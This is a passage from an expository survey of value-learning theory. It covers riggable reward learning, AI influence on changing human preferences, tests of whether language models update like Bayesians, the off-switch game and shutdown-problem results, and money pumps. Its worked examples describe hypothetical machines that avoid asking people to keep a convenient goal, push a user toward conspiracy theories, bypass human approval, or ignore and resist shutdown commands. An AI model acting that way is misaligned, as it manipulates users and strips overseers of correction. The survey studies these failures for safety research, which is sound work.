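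Not every riggable process leads to such a loss. Without the penalty, the child gives up nothing, because each goal gives the same score whichever parent the child asks. The theorem concerns relabelling, which swaps each reward function for another but keeps the rule linking evidence to goals. A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling would make its optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. The relabelling must be affine, so an equal mix of two goals must be replaced by an equal mix of their replacements.

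To prove that riggability implies such a relabelling, Armstrong and colleagues start from a point where two actions lead to different goals on average. They relabel the goals so that the first action scores one point less than the second under every goal. The relabelling also makes the first action score 1 under the average goal that follows it, and the second action score 0 under the average goal that follows it. The agent therefore takes the first action, even though the second scores higher under every goal.

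An unriggable learning process stays unriggable after any affine relabelling of the goals, and the average goal it learns is the same whatever the agent does. If one policy is certain to do better than another on every goal, it therefore also scores higher on the agent's own measure, so the agent never chooses the worse policy over it.

The theorem doesn't establish how likely a real system's goals are to have this pattern. But the pattern can arise in ordinary situations. In the child's case, it took only a small penalty that counted equally against both goals, and spending time or energy often has that effect.

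### A pointless question and a refusal to ask

Armstrong and colleagues built the example as a small grid in which an agent can walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. Taking the money earns 10 points under the banker goal, and taking the stethoscope earns 1 point under the doctor goal. Each step subtracts 0.1 points under either goal. An agent that asks neither parent keeps a goal that is half banker and half doctor.

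They trained one agent with this rule and another with a "counterfactual" rule, explained below, under which the correct goal is whatever the mother would say. The table gives the value of each agent's best policy. The nominal score uses the goal the standard agent adopted, and the true score uses the mother's answer:

| Prior | Standard agent's policy | Nominal score | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
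|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask mother, take money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody, take money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Ask father, do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Ask father, do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

With the first prior, both agents know that the mother will say "banker". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, which takes one step. The standard agent walks to the mother and back first, because its rule uses only answers it has actually received. It learns nothing new by asking, and the detour lowers its score by 0.4 points under either goal.

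With the second prior, the standard agent knows that either parent would say "doctor". Hearing the answer would leave it with the less rewarding goal, so it avoids both parents and takes the money, scoring half of 10 minus 0.1. By the doctor goal, it has only wasted a step. An agent can thus keep a more rewarding goal by not asking, even if nobody would choose that goal for it.

With independent answers, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. Its true score is low because the researchers chose to treat the mother as the authority. If they had chosen the father, the same behaviour would have earned the full 5.2. The refusal to ask doesn't depend on that choice, because both parents would have said "doctor".

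### Learning what someone would have said

The counterfactual rule can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with three instructions to a new agent. If people tell the agent to maximize the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot affect its goal. If they tell it to maximize whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own goal. The third instruction applies the counterfactual rule: the agent must maximize what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but doing so does not change its goal.

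To apply the idea generally, designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$. For each possible environment, they work out which histories the default policy would produce and apply the original learning rule to those:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

The result depends only on the environment, as uninfluenceability requires. In the grid, the default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

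This construction removes the incentive to steer, but designers must specify a lot in advance. They must choose the default policy, and any bias in the answers it would have produced becomes part of the goal. They must also give the agent a way to judge what would have happened, and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to apply. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is a problem for developers who want to correct mistakes after deployment. The same concern motivates the off-switch game, which models when a machine would let a person turn it off.

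Another repair, an algebraic one, adds a correction to the learned reward function after each action so that the average never depends on what the agent did. This makes the process unriggable, but it can create goals like 1.5 times one reward minus half of another.

### When the person changes too

The counterfactual rule assumes there is a right answer for the agent to find. But people's preferences change, and an AI system may be one of the causes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving the person a cognitive state at each step. This state includes whatever affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, such as beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person between states.

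In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at 100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, three showings add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Influencing Bob is therefore the best policy whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while the later Bob would want it always to show them.

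A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, works the other way round. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but he would then come to hate being a poet and rate each step of his new life at −10.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone if the person's reward functions develop differently from how they would have if the system had always done nothing. They then compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximize:

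| Notion | Whose preferences count | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Favours manipulating Bob even with a one-step plan |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences, and pushes Derek into a life he hates |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and still pushes Derek |
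| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could arise | Often permits only inaction |

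Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where switching to another can't raise one version's rating without lowering another's.

Two of these notions closely resemble ideas in Armstrong and colleagues' work. The system's later actions can't alter the preferences a person had at the start, so learning those preferences can be uninfluenceable. Using the natural shifts reward is much like asking what the envelope would have contained if nobody had turned the agent on. Both approaches stop the system from choosing its own goal, but Derek's case shows that neither stops it from changing the person while it pursues that goal.

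Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation and leaves less time for influence to increase reward, but it also makes the system ignore long-term harm. Clickbait gets more engagement today and erodes users' trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. But a long horizon can also encourage influence, as Carroll and colleagues prove for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the change than any policy could achieve without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward will cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

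The right choice can also depend on details that the mathematics leaves out. Suppose Bob's example had the same numbers but involved exercise classes that he hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the system to encourage him. ParetoUD still recommends doing nothing, which seems sensible for the conspiracy theories but too cautious for the exercise classes.

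These examples show that each notion can go wrong, but not how often, and they don't rule out a better ninth notion. They also show that the difficulty isn't just a lack of information, since the system in the model has full information about the person's possible reward functions and how its actions would change them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers will have to trade off caution against making judgments about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help each other in acceptable ways without having settled the theory.

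How closely current training matches any of the eight is open to interpretation. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF similar to the final reward notion, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. They also list RLHF as an example of myopic reward, since it usually optimizes one response at a time.

### Do language models' beliefs have the martingale property?

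The derivation for uninfluenceable learning assumes that the agent has coherent beliefs about the world. Several groups have tested whether language models' beliefs have the martingale property. These tests concern things like coin flips and chemical reactions, not which goal a model will adopt. A model that fails them may not be the kind of agent the derivation assumes. But passing them wouldn't rule out riggable learning, since the child who picks a convenient parent has coherent beliefs.

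In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) illustrate the idea with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict a later patient's outcome directly, or it could first make up results for some of the other missing patients. Its predictions after making up results, averaged over those results, should match the direct prediction, because invented results contain no new evidence.

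They ran a simple version with models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. After seeing 50 flips of a simulated coin, most models passed when they generated another 25 flips, although GPT-4 often failed. Models failed more often when they generated 100 flips. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Some failures on long sequences may come from small errors adding up. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each flip, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100.

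A model can fail an exact test of coherence and still be close to coherent. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) studied why predictions change when the same examples appear in a different order, which shouldn't matter to a Bayesian learner. They traced the effect to the positional encoding, the part of a model that represents where each token is in the text. Even so, the predictions were closer to a Bayesian learner's than to those of a learner that uses observed frequencies as its probabilities. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares models from five families before any fine-tuning and finds that larger and more capable ones update more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

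Two studies that regress changes in belief on earlier beliefs found errors in opposite directions. *Martingale Score* covers six models that reasoned step by step about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. The slope was positive, a sign of belief entrenchment, in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt. The average slope was 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for contested opinions. A slope of 0.10 means that, at each reasoning step, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.03 more on average than a belief of 0.5. Prompting the models to think critically barely changed the overall average slope. In forecasting, predictions tended to be less accurate in combinations with slopes further from zero.

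*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* reports the opposite error in five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their beliefs moved too much in response to new data, whether or not the prompt named the chemicals. The models chose experiments and received real results after each round, and their first update was about three times as large as later ones.

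The two results are compatible, because the models in the first study were mostly elaborating on their own thoughts, while those in the second kept receiving new data. But both studies used an AI judge to infer beliefs from text, and its errors can distort the slope. If the judge overestimates the earlier belief, the next change will look too low, which pushes the slope down. In the biochemistry study, a simulated agent with perfectly rational beliefs got a slope of −0.035 when its beliefs were measured with this kind of noise. Correcting for the noise brought the agent's slope to 0.002, and the language models still overreacted after the same correction.

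Random misreadings therefore can't explain the positive slopes in *Martingale Score*, and may have made them look smaller than they were. But a systematic misreading could explain them. If models state a view tentatively at first and more firmly later, a judge might mistake the change in tone for growing confidence.

*From Drift to Coherence* reads probabilities directly from the model, so it doesn't need a judge. Two small open-weight models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with a few answers the model gave independently reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones.

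Settling down didn't make the beliefs more accurate. Without the independent answers at the start, the distribution Llama 3.1 8B reached on a set of commonsense questions favoured the right option 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers asked each question once.

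## Safety guarantees that assume coherent probability

Several safety results for value learning are theorems about idealized machines or people. Some assume a machine that maximizes expected utility and updates by conditionalization, which language models do only roughly. Others assume a person who always decides correctly, or whose mistakes follow a simple pattern. The difference matters because developers have much more control over a machine's design than over how people answer.

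### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would let a person turn it off. Their model is a small assistance game, in which the machine tries to maximize the person's utility without knowing what it is. The machine is considering an action that is worth $U$ to the person, and it has three options:

- Act immediately, which gives the person $U$.
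- Switch itself off, which gives the person 0.
- Defer, by proposing the action and letting the person either approve it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the person approves the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0. Then deferring is never worse than the other two options, and it's strictly better if the machine thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. The proof is short. Deferring gives the person $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so

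$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

This argument makes the strong assumption that the machine is certain the person will decide correctly, but it assumes little about the machine's other probabilities. Under that assumption, deferring does at least as well as the alternatives whatever $U$ turns out to be, so the machine should defer even if its beliefs about $U$ are incoherent.

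*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to show how demanding this assumption is. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. It treats her utility from the booking as equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, while not booking is worth 0. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If the assistant asks first, there is a 90% chance that Alice would like the hotel, in which case the booking is worth 45 on average. Otherwise she says no, which is worth 0. Asking first therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

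Now suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, however much is at stake. She sometimes turns down a hotel she would like and sometimes accepts one she wouldn't, which would be worth −5 on average. The value of deferring becomes

$$0.9(1-e) \times 45 + 0.1e \times (-5) = 40.5 - 41e$$

This is less than 40 if $e$ is above about 1.2%. Raters disagree with their own earlier answers much more often than that.

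Deferring would remain the better choice at a much higher error rate if the assistant were less confident. If it thought Alice's utility was equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, booking without asking would be worth 10 and deferring would be worth 18 − 26$e$, so deferring would be better up to an error rate of 31%. A machine has the least incentive to defer when it is most confident, even if it is wrong.

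### Which mistakes matter

People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the person approve the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. This is the Bradley–Terry formula for a choice between acting and switching off. If Alice's mistakes follow this pattern, the hotel assistant does better to defer until her overall error rate reaches about 8%, because most of her mistakes concern hotels she barely likes or dislikes. It isn't clear that real mistakes are so harmless. A rater who misses a serious error in a long answer is wrong about something important, and in one of the experiments that Kühberger describes, a framing effect appeared only when the payoffs were larger.

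For a machine whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of deferring over the machine's best alternative is

$$v\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly approval becomes more likely as the action gets better, and a correction means the person overrules the machine's best guess. If the person's answers don't depend on $U$, the first term is zero and deferring cannot help. If the machine is certain of $U$, the variance is zero, so it should defer only to someone who never makes mistakes. This can be sensible, because a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

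Designers could strengthen the incentive by making the machine more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but this would also make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

Wrong refusals and wrong approvals also have different effects. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate the machine's choice from five numbers: the probability $p^+$ that the action is good, its average value if it is good ($u^+$) or bad ($u^-$), and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case ($r^+$ and $r^-$). With $p^- = 1 - p^+$, deferring is better than acting if

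$$p^-\, r^-\, |u^-| > p^+ (1 - r^+)\, u^+$$

The left side is the harm the person would prevent, and the right side is the benefit they would block. (The theorem as printed has an error in one term, but the proof leads to this condition.) If Alice wrongly refuses 2% of the hotels she would like, she loses 0.81 points on average, which is more than the 0.5 she could save by refusing every bad one. But if she never refuses a hotel she would like, the assistant should keep asking her even if she accepts 90% of the bad ones. So wording that makes people too ready to agree wouldn't give a machine a reason to avoid asking, but it would make people's approval a poor safeguard.

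Wängberg and colleagues say their five numbers are enough for any pattern of human error. That claim holds only if the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how good a good action is, or how bad a bad one is. When Alice's mistakes follow the $\pi(U)$ formula and her overall error rate is 8%, booking and deferring are about equally good, but the five-number calculation favours booking by 1.7 points.

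### Good's theorem on free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose you have to choose one of several options, and can first learn for free which of several possibilities is true. Good proved that

$$\sum_E p(E) \max_f \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \ge \max_f \mathbb{E}[f]$$

where $f$ is an option and $E$ is what you might learn. The left side is the expected value of learning first and then choosing, and the right side is the expected value of choosing now.

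To see why, let $f^*$ be the option that looks best now. Whatever you learn, the best option then will look at least as good as $f^*$ does. By the martingale property, the values you might later assign to $f^*$ average to the value you assign to it now. Learning first is therefore at least as good as choosing $f^*$ immediately, and strictly better if something you might learn would make another option look better than $f^*$.

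The proof assumes that you maximize expected utility and are certain that you will update by conditionalization and then choose the best option. It also assumes that learning takes no time, money or effort and doesn't change your options or utilities. The last assumption can fail if asking people what they want changes what they want.

Good's theorem doesn't assume that the source of information is reliable. A coherent hotel assistant could still refuse to defer to Alice, because deferring means doing what she says as well as learning from it. If she makes mistakes 2% of the time, deferring is worth about 39.7, while hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, the same as booking without asking. After a no, the assistant would think there was only a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. Booking would still have an expected value of 2.8, because the gain from a hotel she likes is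 much larger than the loss from one she dislikes. The assistant would therefore have no reason to avoid hearing her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

### Why a machine might decline free information

Neth also questions whether AI systems would satisfy the assumptions of Good's theorem. Designers might want a machine that is especially careful to avoid bad outcomes, as many people are. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a decision theory for such agents, and agents that follow it can avoid information because it might mislead them.

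For example, suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to a person, switching off is worth 0, and the machine can ask an adviser who is right 75% of the time. A cautious rule starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of getting it. If the adviser says yes, acting is worth −1 + 2 × 0.75² = 0.125 under this rule, so the machine would act. Before the machine asks, though, the plan of following the advice has a 12.5% chance of −1, a 50% chance of 0 and a 37.5% chance of 1. Under the rule, this plan is worth −1 + 0.875² + 0.375² = −0.09. The machine therefore prefers to switch itself off without asking, whereas an expected utility maximizer would value the plan at 0.25.

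A machine might also have a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single number, which would be reasonable if it had little evidence. Suppose it judges each option by the lowest expected value in the range. It can bet on a fair coin, winning 2 for heads and losing 1 for tails, so the bet's expected value is 0.5. Someone offers to tell it whether "the coin landed heads" and some unrelated statement are both true or both false, or only one is true. The machine knows nothing about the unrelated statement, so its probability for that statement ranges from 0 to 1. After either message, its probability for heads would also range from 0 to 1, and it would refuse the bet, so by its own standards it does better not to hear the message.

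Neth's remaining objection is that exact conditionalization is computationally hard and any physical system can malfunction, so a machine that knows this should give some probability to updating incorrectly. If Alice is perfectly reliable but the hotel assistant has a probability $d$ of updating the wrong way on her answer, listening to her is worth 40.5 − 41$d$, the same as if she had made the mistakes herself. Neth points out that any positive probability of failing to conditionalize makes it rational to reject free information in some situation.

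If the person is always right and their answer takes effect automatically, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives in every case, so none of these objections applies. But people are sometimes wrong, so whether the machine defers depends on its prior beliefs about what they want. The off-switch approach was attractive partly because designers wouldn't have to specify the correct reward function in advance, but Neth argues that specifying the correct prior is probably just as hard.

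### A defence of approximately coherent machines

The best reply is that small departures from coherence usually have small effects. If a machine has a probability $d$ of misusing an answer, and misusing it lowers utility by at most $L$, then the risk reduces the value of listening by at most $dL$. The machine should still listen if the information is worth more than $dL$. With a 5% chance of misusing Alice's answer, the confident hotel assistant would do better to book immediately, but the assistant that thinks her utility could be anywhere from −40 to 60 would still do better to listen.

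Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, provide some support for this reply. In each of 1,000 simulations, a machine observed 30 noisy choices by a simulated person and estimated the person's utility function by four methods. One method produced a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty, and a machine using it never deferred. The other three tracked uncertainty with different degrees of approximation. Machines using them sometimes deferred, and the choice among the three made relatively little difference.

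They also answer the objection about imprecise probabilities. A machine can use ordinary Bayesian methods to learn about a person whose preferences are imprecise, so its own probabilities don't need to be imprecise. As for risk aversion, designers could avoid building it in, although Neth considers it a significant drawback if AI systems can't share an attitude that many people have.

This defence gives a good reason to expect approximately coherent machines to defer in many ordinary cases, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. None of the simulated machines was uncertain about its own updating, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the question of conditionalization remains open. The bound is least helpful when the machine is nearly certain, because the machine then expects to gain little from listening. Neth adds that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic if the action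 is irreversible.

### When the machine knows more than the person

Even a coherent machine and a perfectly rational person can fail to satisfy the assumptions of the off-switch theorem. In Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, each of them may know something that the other doesn't. One example involves a machine that has code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer's operating system is old or new, and only the machine knows which system the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

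| | Code for old system | Code for new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always defers, the person's best policy is to approve the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Even though the machine and the person want the same thing, they can do better if the machine sometimes bypasses the person. If it runs code for the old system without asking and defers only when it has code for the new system, the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

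Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring can be optimal if the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows, or if the machine can report everything it has observed. But partial progress towards either condition can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the person the exact version, instead of only its first digit, raises the best average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the machine then defers for only one type of code instead of both.

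### When the machine has the wrong model

A machine can be coherent and still assign zero probability to the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in an assistance game (the older name is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL). A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the value of the risky action and tells the machine what to do.

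There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the machine's reward function. A machine with this error assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person says. In 5% of cases the action is actually worth −50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average payoff is −1.05.

Giving the person a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it. If engineers hard-code the machine to obey, the person has a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But this benefit can disappear if the machine can avoid situations where the command works.

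The faulty machine's beliefs can be coherent, but no evidence will correct them, because the machine has ruled out the correct reward function from the start. The sign error is an extreme case, but Carey notes that an incorrect prior can cause the same problem. An incorrect theory of how people choose might also cause it. A machine that assumes every answer reflects one stable set of scores would treat a framing effect as evidence about what the person values, and could become very confident in a mistaken conclusion.

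Repeated interactions cause further problems. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider a 100-round game. If the machine proposes a bad action in the first round and the person tells it to shut down, the machine learns only that this action is bad, so it can do more good by staying on and proposing something else. Letting the person say "wait" restores the incentive to obey, because someone who wanted a different proposal would have said "wait" instead of telling the machine to shut down. Feedback also takes time. In the hotel example, if asking Alice lowers the payoff by more than half a point, booking without asking is better even if she never makes mistakes.

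Freedman and Gleave argue that such failures may be fairly safe, because a disobedient machine in their examples usually pauses or seeks more information instead of carrying out the rejected action. This is encouraging for failures caused by repetition, but Carey's faulty machine does carry out the rejected action. The hotel assistant would too if Alice's error rate were 2% and the assistant were free to ignore her.

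### Recovering preferences from comparisons

Guarantees for ordinary reward modelling concern statistical accuracy. A reward model that can represent the true scores will recover them from enough data, up to a constant added to every score, if people's choices are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and if the comparisons connect all the options, directly or through other options. For two responses whose scores differ by one point, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.07 after 1,000 comparisons and 0.007 after 100,000.

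This result depends on how people choose, and doesn't require the machine to have any beliefs, coherent or not. If people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the estimates converge to whichever scores fit best, and these may be misleading. In the earlier example, 60% of raters prefer A to B but the best-fitting scores put B first, so collecting more data would only bring the reward model's estimates closer to those incorrect scores.

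The gaps between scores depend especially heavily on the formula. Benavoli and colleagues point out that if people always chose the option with the higher utility, we could learn the order of the options from their choices but not how far apart they were. RLHF relies on the gaps between scores, and a reward model estimates them from how often people choose the less popular option. The estimates are therefore correct only if people's choices vary as the formula assumes.

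A weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, is enough to recover only the order of the options, provided every pair comes up equally often. Under this condition, if a majority prefers A to B, then A does at least as well as B against every other option. A therefore has the higher average win rate, and the reward model gives it the higher score. But even this condition often fails, both in experiments with people and in Chawla and colleagues' tests of language models.

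Neither guarantee rules out that another wording of the question would have produced different scores.

### Results that need less

One way to require less of people is to stop forcing them to choose. Suppose a rater cares about accuracy and friendliness but has no fixed trade-off between them. When she has to choose, the weight she gives accuracy varies between occasions, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and friendliness gets the rest. If A is half a point better than B on both criteria, she always picks A. If A is two points better on accuracy but one point worse on friendliness, its weighted score is still half a point higher on average, but she picks it only about 80% of the time.

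Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person whose weights on several criteria vary appears to make random mistakes, and more of them when the criteria conflict. Their formula resembles He and Natenzon's modified score model. A machine certain of her average weights would treat the variation as error, even though she is perfectly consistent on each criterion, and would have no reason to defer to her.

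The proposed solution lets people say that neither option is better, and has the machine learn a separate utility function for each criterion. The machine rejects an option only if another one dominates it, for example by being better on every criterion. If the person is rational on each criterion, the machine never has to reject deferring to them.

This is weaker than the original theorem, which says that deferring is the best choice for an uncertain machine. With several criteria, acting immediately may also survive, and the theorem doesn't determine which surviving option the machine will pick. Benavoli and colleagues say that an undecided machine takes no action, but designers would have to build in that rule. The proof still assumes that the machine reasons in a Bayesian way, so it relaxes the assumptions about the person much more than those about the machine.

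Another approach makes obedience a priority instead of deriving it from uncertainty. In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the machine first compares options by whether they comply with the person's shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. A large fixed bonus for complying wouldn't be enough, because the benefits of completing enough tasks could exceed it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi that also ranks goals in strict order and doesn't need uncertainty about preferences.

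This kind of machine could obey even if it was badly wrong about what people value. But strict priorities can be impractical when outcomes are uncertain. A robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive anywhere, because every trip carries some risk of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is more manageable because the instruction is clear. However, their model assumes the instruction has been issued, so it doesn't cover a machine that stops people from issuing one.

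Designers could also give the machine incomplete preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, a machine that prefers what would happen if its shutdown button stayed unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and a machine with the opposite preference will try to cause the button to be pressed. Thornley proposes a machine that has preferences between histories of the same length but none between histories of different lengths. This lack of preference differs from indifference, because slightly improving one of two histories of different lengths would make an indifferent machine prefer it, while Thornley's machine would still have no preference.

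*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in small grid games. The agents collected coins and could lengthen the game by reaching a button. They learned to choose each available length almost equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

Thorstad objects that this can make an agent much less useful. If a long game offered 100 coins and a short game offered one, such an agent would average about 50, while an ordinary agent would always choose the long game. The loss is hard to avoid, because an agent that sought longer games when they were valuable enough would again have a reason to resist shutdown.

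Thorstad also partly defends the off-switch approach. Thornley's theorem is about what a machine prefers before anyone asks it to shut down. An urgent request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so a machine that cares about people may then prefer to comply. But it must interpret the request correctly, and Carey's example shows what can happen if its model is wrong.

The table separates what each result requires of the machine from what it requires of the person:

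| Result | Machine | Person | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring is never worse (off-switch theorem) | Aims to benefit the person and is certain that the person decides correctly; coherent beliefs about $U$ aren't needed | Approves an action exactly when it is beneficial | One decision, free feedback, and no relevant information that only the machine has |
| Free information never lowers expected value (Good) | Maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will conditionalize | No requirement | Learning is free and leaves options and utilities unchanged |
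| Deferring to a fallible person is better than acting | Maximizes expected utility with a sound model of the person's mistakes | Prevents more harm than the benefit they block | As for the off-switch theorem |
| An uninfluenceable learning process is unriggable | Has coherent beliefs about the world | No consistency required | The goal depends only on facts that the machine can't alter |
| A reward model recovers true scores | No coherent beliefs needed | Makes independent choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model | Enough connected comparisons and a sufficiently flexible model |
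| A reward model recovers the majority's ranking | No coherent beliefs needed | Satisfies strong stochastic transitivity | Enough data, with every pair equally common, and a sufficiently flexible model |
| Deferring is never ruled out (several criteria) | Reasons in a Bayesian way | Is rational on each criterion but may have no overall ranking | A further rule for choosing among the remaining options |
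| Shutdown instructions take priority | Ranks obedience above every task; needs no uncertainty about preferences | Gives a clear instruction | The machine doesn't interfere with the instruction |
| No preference about how long to keep running | Has deliberately incomplete preferences | No requirement | Training works outside simple games, and designers accept the lost performance |

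## How choosing the questions can steer the inferred preferences

Other people can exploit a person's incoherent preferences in two ways. They can offer a series of trades or bets that each look acceptable but together leave the person worse off. Or, if a system is learning from the person's answers, they can choose questions that lead it to the conclusion they want. The second is the bigger concern for value learning, because it can work even if the person never accepts a bad deal and answers every question accurately.

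### Trading in a circle

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 (A). The dean could instead offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank means only slightly lower pay, but prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. The dean charges $20 each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The academic ends up with the original offer, $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

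This is a money pump. It relies on the idea that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would pay at least a little to swap.

An academic who knew about all three swaps in advance could avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. They would accept the last swap, from B to A. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave them with A, and they would rather keep C. So they should swap A for C and stop, having paid once for something they prefer.

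Gustafsson's reply is to change the offers. The academic again starts with A and knows the whole sequence, which ends as soon as they accept something:

1. Pay a small fee to keep A.
2. Swap A for B for free.
3. Swap A for C for free.

At the third offer, the academic would take C. So the second offer is a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first offer is then a choice between paying for A and ending up with B, so they pay. They could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but they can foresee that they wouldn't refuse the third.

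The earlier pump in *Money Pump with Foresight* relies on an exploiter who persists after a refusal. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that backward reasoning in that pump assumes people would trust themselves to choose sensibly even after a foolish choice. The three offers above don't need this assumption, because the recommended choice always ends the sequence.

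The academic could also plan to refuse every offer and stick to the plan. At the third offer, they would then keep A even though they could have C, which they prefer. Gustafsson rejects this solution because he thinks a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Someone who thinks that past plans also matter can have cyclic preferences and still avoid the pump.

A group can be money-pumped even if each member's preferences are consistent. Condorcet's three raters, voting by majority, also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If they all foresee how the later votes would go, two of them will vote to pay a small fee for A, since they prefer it to B. A reward model can't be pumped this way with a fixed set of responses, because its scores can't form a cycle, but an AI judge that compares responses in pairs could be.

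### Betting against a predictable change of mind

Beliefs that change predictably allow a similar kind of exploitation, known as a Dutch book. Suppose someone gives a statement probability 0.6 today but expects to give it 0.7, on average, tomorrow. A bookmaker offers three deals, each of which the person considers fair at the time:

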